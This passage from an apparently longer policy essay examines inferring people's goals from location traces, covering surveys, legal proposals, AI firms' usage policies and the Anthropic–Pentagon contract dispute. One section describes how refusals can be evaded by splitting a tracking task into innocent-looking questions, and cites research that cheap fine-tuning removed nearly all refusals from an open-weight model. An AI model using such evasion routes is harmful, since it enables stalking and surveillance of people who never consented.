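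| Identity | Warrant to demand phone locations; the steps leading to a name are still in dispute | Some limits on selling precise traces | GDPR applies if someone is reasonably likely to identify the person | In the US, coarse but unique traces, and names found by matching a purchased trace with public records |

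## Whether inferring goals needs rules of its own

Few existing laws cover the step at which an analyst or a program infers from a stop at a hospital that someone is probably a patient. Whether that step needs its own rules depends partly on what bothers people about being tracked. They might object to anyone having the record, to what others infer from it, or only to certain recipients having it.

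### What people object to

Martin and Nissenbaum (2020), in *What Is It About Location?*, tried to separate these objections with three surveys of about 1,500 people from a nationally representative American panel. Each person took one survey and rated 30 short scenarios from −100 (definitely not OK) to +100 (definitely OK). In the first survey, a recipient such as the FBI or a data broker acquired location data and used it to find out whether a person had been at a certain place. The second survey added how long the tracking lasted, and the third also added a conclusion, such as whether the person had a chronic illness or how regularly they voted. The table gives the average ratings for two of the recipients.

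| Recipient | Place | Place and duration | Place, duration and conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | 0 | −11 | −36 |
| Commercial service such as Yelp | −47 | −46 | −47 |

Who received the data mattered most in the scenarios. People objected to data brokers whether or not the scenario stated a conclusion, scoring them about −50 either way. The FBI scored neutral without a stated conclusion but lost most of its advantage over brokers when there was one. It made little difference whether the data came from a phone, a camera or a plate reader. In the first survey, people also rated tracking someone to a medical clinic no worse than tracking them to a restaurant, which complicates the case for laws built on lists of sensitive places.

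The length of the tracking mattered much less in the third survey than in the second. Martin and Nissenbaum conclude that people who worry about long surveillance are really worried about what it lets someone infer. That is plausible, but the design allows another explanation. The survey paired recipients with conclusions at random, so some people judged a case in which the FBI inferred how susceptible someone was to shoe advertisements. They may have objected because this was none of the FBI's business, and might have accepted an inference that served an obvious purpose.

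A follow-up with about 300 online workers compared scenarios that mentioned only "location data" with scenarios that also named a place. Naming a place lowered the FBI's rating from +30 to about +10, and the rating for a mapping app as the source of the data from +25 to −7. Someone who taps "allow" on a request for "location" may therefore be agreeing to something they would reject if told what the data could show.

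A later survey complicates this. In *From "I have nothing to hide" to "It looks like stalking"*, Awasthi, Abrar and colleagues (2025) gave 1,405 Americans five scenarios each, with a map or chart of the data. People were less comfortable sharing a detailed map of their most frequent trips than sharing the places they visited. But when the map also showed an inferred purpose for each trip, comfort was not detectably lower than for places visited. Comfort also depended on the stated use of the data. Compared with showing advertisements, the odds of a more comfortable answer were 1.8 times as high for designing walking and cycling routes, and about half as high for simply monitoring someone's movements.

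The two teams' findings also differ on how much blurring a location matters to people. Awasthi and colleagues found that people were more comfortable sharing a coarse home area than the places they visited, but no more comfortable sharing their exact home location than those places. In Martin and Nissenbaum's pilot study, describing the data as a city instead of GPS coordinates raised ratings by only 8 points on the 200-point scale. The results may differ because people can appreciate a difference in precision more easily on a map than in words.

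People in both surveys had to imagine the inferences. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States real inferences that a language model had drawn from their own chat histories. The participants rated 215 inferences. They were mostly curious about them, and their comfort averaged 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. Comfort was lowest for inferences that were both intrusive and surprising, averaging 1.7.

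Comfort again varied greatly with who received the inference. It averaged 3.75 if the chatbot company used the inference to improve conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used it, and 2.34 if outside software acted on it. The participants were few, fairly young and familiar with AI, and they had chosen to use the chatbot. Someone whose car passes a camera has made no such choice, so the high comfort scores probably don't carry over to movement data.

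A rule would have to cover both data and inferences to address people's objections. They disliked brokers receiving their data, whatever was inferred from it, and they were uncomfortable when a recipient they trusted inferred more than they expected.

### The case for separate rules

Harmless-looking records can support sensitive conclusions. Suppose the office worker goes to the hospital every Tuesday, and a broker deletes all hospital stops from its files. The files still show her phone leaving the office at 12:40, disappearing for 45 minutes and returning from the same direction. Records of other people's phones, from an app without such a filter, show that most trips in that direction at that hour end at the hospital. A program can then infer the deleted stop by combining those records with what remains of hers.

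Her consent would not cover this, even if she had read the screen carefully, because the inference depends on other people's data and perhaps on a method invented after she agreed. Monteiro and colleagues saw a mild version of the problem when 15 of their 18 participants raised concerns about how the system could have known something, even though the inferences came from the participants' own ChatGPT histories. The researchers argue that collecting less data can't fully control inference, since people still have to supply whatever the task requires. A navigation app, for example, needs the user's position to give directions.

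The cost of hiring a detective once protected people whom nobody had a strong reason to follow. Software agents have since identified volunteers from simulated traces for a few dollars each. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Privacy*, say that capable models have become much easier and cheaper to access, and warn that attackers can use them to infer personal traits from public posts. Laws that allow the sale of coarse data or data without names rely partly on the data being too much trouble to analyze.

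### The case against

Opponents reply that inference is ordinary reasoning, which a law cannot easily single out. A navigation app infers a goal when it guesses you are going home, and so does a neighbour who sees you carrying a suitcase and assumes you are travelling. A ban on concluding that someone is ill would also be easy to avoid. An advertising system could learn that people who leave the office at 12:40 on Tuesdays respond to advertisements for compression stockings, and show them these advertisements without labelling them as patients.

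In the United States, rules on inferring goals also face a constitutional difficulty. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of doctors' prescribing records and their use in marketing. The Court treated creating and sharing information as speech. A company could argue that a conclusion about a customer is also protected speech.

Broad limits would also restrict useful systems that depend on inferring goals, such as assistive robot arms, traffic warnings and estimates of commuting. A wrong guess about the office worker would do much less damage if a broker could not sell the worker's trace, and so would a wrong guess about Alek Schott if a deputy could not stop him without a genuine reason.

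Supporters' best answer is that a law can cover certain conclusions about an identifiable person, such as illness or criminal intent, when an organisation records, sells or acts on them, without defining inference in general. European law already considers what can be inferred from data as well as what they explicitly contain. A stored conclusion can also do harm before anyone uses it to make a decision, because it can leak, or another company can buy it for a purpose its maker never considered.

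Opponents can fairly respond that this is really a rule about storage, sale and decisions, and that lawmakers should write it that way. They are mostly right about the flagged driver. A stop is a visible act with legal conditions, and tightening those conditions would help him more than regulating the software's reasoning. Their argument is weaker for advertising audience categories. Most laws do not treat showing a woman an advertisement for a pram as a decision about her, so the label assigned to her may be the only thing a rule can apply to.

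### Proposals from legal scholars

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019) propose requiring organisations to justify high-risk inferences in advance. An inference is high-risk if it invades privacy or damages reputations, is hard to verify, and is used in important decisions. The organisation would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and method are reliable. The person concerned could challenge the result afterwards.

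In Schott's case, the proposal would have required the Border Patrol to explain why an overnight hotel stay suggests smuggling and to produce an error rate. The agency has published nothing that would meet those requirements. But the proposal builds on European data protection law, which has separate rules for the police. Drivers also can't challenge an inference they don't know about, and Schott learned of the one about him through a lawsuit.

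For an audience category, much would depend on how the broker words its claim. In the earlier example, the broker could accurately say that people in the "expectant parent" category are three times as likely as average to be expectant parents, but the label itself would be wrong about nearly all of them. A regulator would have to require brokers to justify the label they sell. Even then, the proposal might not apply, because showing an advertisement is seldom an important decision.

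*Information Privacy and the Inference Economy* (Solow-Niederman, 2022) argues that privacy law focuses on the relationship between a person and whoever collects that person's data. Machine learning involves people outside that relationship, because a company can learn a pattern from one group's data and apply it to someone else. The article therefore asks regulators to consider the power of whoever processes the data, as well as each person's control over their own data.

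This describes the driver's position well. His own record shows a trip to Carrizo Springs, which becomes suspicious only when someone compares it with other drivers' trips. Regulators who followed the argument would look first at the agency or vendor that can make the comparison, and less at the owner of each camera. Similarly, a broker could learn how expectant parents move from women who entered a due date in an app, then apply the pattern to a woman who has told nobody she is pregnant. The article is better at showing whom the law overlooks than at supplying a test that would have stopped either inference.

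In *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), Solove argues against the other common approach, which gives extra protection to listed kinds of sensitive data. He says ordinary data can reveal the same things, so the lists either miss much of the danger or expand to include nearly everything. He would instead regulate each use of data according to its harm and risk.

Under this approach, an "early riser" category would face few limits if it were used only to sell coffee, but more if an insurer used it to set premiums. The driver would benefit because an hour at the roadside is a serious harm whatever data led to it, so the police would need better evidence for a search than for a letter. But harm would be difficult to prove early enough. The first Kochava complaint failed because it described what buyers might do, and a harm-based law would face the same argument unless it also covered a sufficient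 risk of harm.

Other writers propose protecting thoughts directly. *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (Ienca and Andorno, 2017) proposed a right to mental privacy, mainly with brain recordings in mind. California has protected neural data since 2025, but its definition excludes anything inferred from non-neural information, so it doesn't cover a guess based on someone's route. *Beyond neural data* (Magee, Ienca and Farahany, 2024) argues for protecting other bodily measurements that reveal mental states, such as eye movements.

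Extending mental privacy to location traces would cover both the driver's supposed plan to smuggle and a shopper's supposed plan to have a baby. But it would also cover too much, because criminal courts routinely judge intent and a detective who finds a man with a crowbar outside a closed shop has to guess his purpose. A workable version would have to specify which methods or uses are forbidden, as the other proposals already try to do. Calling route analysis mind reading may also make a weak guess sound more reliable than it is.

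In *Beware the Intention Economy*, Chaudhary and Penn (2024) warn that conversational AI could draw out people's plans, predict them and sell them, so that companies bid to influence a choice before the person has made it. For example, an assistant might combine a question about sleeping badly with a record of late drives home to predict that someone will want a holiday, then influence that choice by offering to book one.

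Their warning has little bearing on Schott, unless police become buyers in such a market. It matters more for advertising, where present categories show only hints of a shift from "visited a birthing class" to "will choose a pram this week". The evidence so far is thin. The shopping-mall experiment showed that coupons chosen from people's paths can change what they buy, but 69% of the shoppers ignored them. A ban on trading intentions would also have to deal with search advertising, which has long sold access to people who type in what they want.

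### What AI companies allow

AI companies have rules of their own. In 2025 Anthropic's usage policy barred customers from predictive policing and from tracking a person's location without consent. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 barred assessing someone's risk of committing a crime solely from personal traits or profiling, much as the EU's AI Act does. A company that runs its own model can train it to refuse such requests, and the company can also check its logs for misuse and close accounts.

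The difficulty is that a rescue volunteer and a stalker might use the same words to ask where a phone probably went after its last known position. Someone can also split a task into innocent-looking questions, asking first which buildings are near some coordinates and later who works in one of them. Many systems that infer intentions from movement also don't need a language model. InMarket derived its categories by comparing phone locations with a map, and a rule that flags short trips to the border is even simpler.

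Governments are a harder case because they can press suppliers to change their rules. Anthropic supplied its model Claude to the US Defense Department. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion, the company had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans" and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept, and it refused on the 26th. He formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March, and three days later the department ordered that Anthropic's products be removed within 180 days.

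Anthropic's chief executive set out its position in a public statement. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, supported lawful foreign intelligence work but called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements without a warrant, and argued that AI can assemble scattered data into a picture of anyone's life "automatically and at massive scale". ACLU and CDT (2026) asked to file a brief on the importance of such limits. (CDT is the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group.)

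The department said it wanted the model for "all lawful purposes". According to Zeale's *Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic technology*, its undersecretary Emil Michael argued that the department would never engage in mass domestic surveillance because it was already unlawful. Hegseth also argued that a supplier's restrictions could make a model stop working during a military operation.

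Both sides said they wanted lawful use, but the law on purchased movement data is unsettled. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the department could act on its own reading of the law until a court rejected it. Under Anthropic's terms, a private company would use its contract to set a limit that Congress had not. There is a real objection to leaving that choice to a company, since voters cannot remove it and it may change its policy when it likes. But if Michael was right that the department would never do what the surveillance restriction prohibited, the restriction should have caused it little trouble beyond arguments over what counts as mass surveillance.

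The courts have disagreed so far. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation made under a different law, calling it unlawful retaliation, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the department's decision reasonable and rejected the retaliation claim. Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*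 that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. These rulings concern what the government may do to a supplier that refuses its demands, and do not decide whether it may analyse purchased location data.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department at the end of February. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) points out that the first version protected only "private information", which would have left out location data bought from brokers. An amendment on 2 March closed this gap by prohibiting deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including with "commercially acquired" personal information. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) adds that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement to use the company's services.

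The department therefore accepted a written limit on the data Amodei had described. But Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal with the Department of Defense* warns that the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could greatly weaken the clause. An analyst who searches a large purchased file for foreign suspects will also process Americans' movements, and could call this incidental.

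Neither company's terms would have helped Schott, because a contract clause restricts only the customer that signed it. The Border Patrol belongs to a different department, and there is no public evidence that its software used either company's model.

### Testing models, and models that anyone can run

Developers can test a model for profiling and re-identification before releasing it. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab and colleagues (2023) had language models guess traits such as location, income and sex from people's Reddit comments. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. In the Swiss experiment, Thees and colleagues ran a similar test on movement data, and also counted wrong names and cases in which the agent declined to answer. Both counts are essential because a model that names everyone will get more names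 right but is also more dangerous to the people it misidentifies.

A good test would use consenting volunteers, give human investigators the same cases and repeat each run. It would also measure a model's ability separately from how often it refuses. A model that refuses 95% of requests to find someone's home may be safe when people use it through a company's website, but unsafe once somebody removes the refusals.

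That matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers that make them work so that anyone can download and run them. A licence can forbid surveillance, but the developer can't see users' requests or close their accounts. Further training can also remove a model's refusals. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) removed nearly all refusals from Meta's model with less than $200 of extra training. A developer can decide not to publish a model after a worrying test result, but no one can recall copies that people already have.

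A person running a private model still needs a trace, and usually some public record that links it to a name. Limits on collecting and selling traces therefore hinder the use of every model, including those no company controls. They don't affect police forces and brokers that already hold the data, but a legislature can order these organisations to keep records and open them to inspection.

### Error reports, audits and a limit on stops

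Lopez argues that legislatures should write such rules instead of waiting for judges, and cites the federal wiretap law of 1968, which followed Supreme Court rulings on telephone surveillance. That law is a useful model for error reporting. Officials must report each wiretap, and the published figures include how many intercepted conversations were incriminating and how many arrests and convictions followed. London's Metropolitan Police also publicly reports false alerts from its live facial recognition cameras.

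A comparable law for travel patterns would make agencies publish how many vehicles they flagged, stopped and searched, and what they found. Schott would still have been stopped, but the stop would have counted as a failed flag instead of being lost among traffic warnings. The law's weakness is that agencies would report on themselves. If a poor success rate threatened the programme's budget, officers would have a reason to record a small amount of marijuana as a success, or to leave the flag out of the file.

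Audits can catch some of this because an outsider picks the records to examine. The Homeland Security inspector general's audit uncovered misuse of phone location data. But an auditor who can only recommend changes may have to wait years for them, and a law can give the organisations it covers too much discretion. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an audit for bias. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. Employers could decide whether their software fell under the law, so a missing report did not prove a violation.

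Auditing an audience category would be fairly cheap. If an auditor asked 400 randomly chosen people in an "expectant parent" category whether they were expecting a child, and 24 said yes, the true share would probably lie between 4% and 9%. Buyers would learn how accurate the category was, and the broker might have to rename it. The audit would not help the women whom the broker had labelled correctly, and it might encourage the broker to find more of them.

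The most direct protection for drivers would be a rule that a travel pattern alone cannot justify a stop. In the earlier example, a flag left the odds of trafficking at about 1 to 125. To raise the chance to even 1 in 5, an officer would need another fact that was about 31 times as common among traffickers as among other drivers. A tip from a reliable informant might be that strong, but a rental car would not be. A second camera sighting on the same trip would add little, because it is hardly independent of the first.

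Such a rule would achieve little if a traffic offence counted as the additional fact, because a patient officer can find one for almost any driver. The rule would also have to bar the Border Patrol from requesting a stop based on a pattern alone. The officer would have to record the request in the report so that a judge could see why the stop happened.

Lopez describes a model state law from a University of Colorado clinic that would limit geofence searches to serious crimes for which other methods had failed or were not feasible. If the law were applied to travel patterns, the limit to serious crimes would change little, because drug trafficking is a serious crime. The requirement to try other methods first would matter more, because a standing alert runs before any investigation, when no other method can have failed.

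These limits would make some criminals harder to catch. David Zayas was trafficking drugs, and police stopped him because of his routes. Under a strict rule, they would have had to watch him, find a witness or wait for other evidence, and he might have made a tenth trip in the meantime. Without published error counts, a legislature cannot tell how many cases like his it would lose for each driver it spared a mistaken stop.
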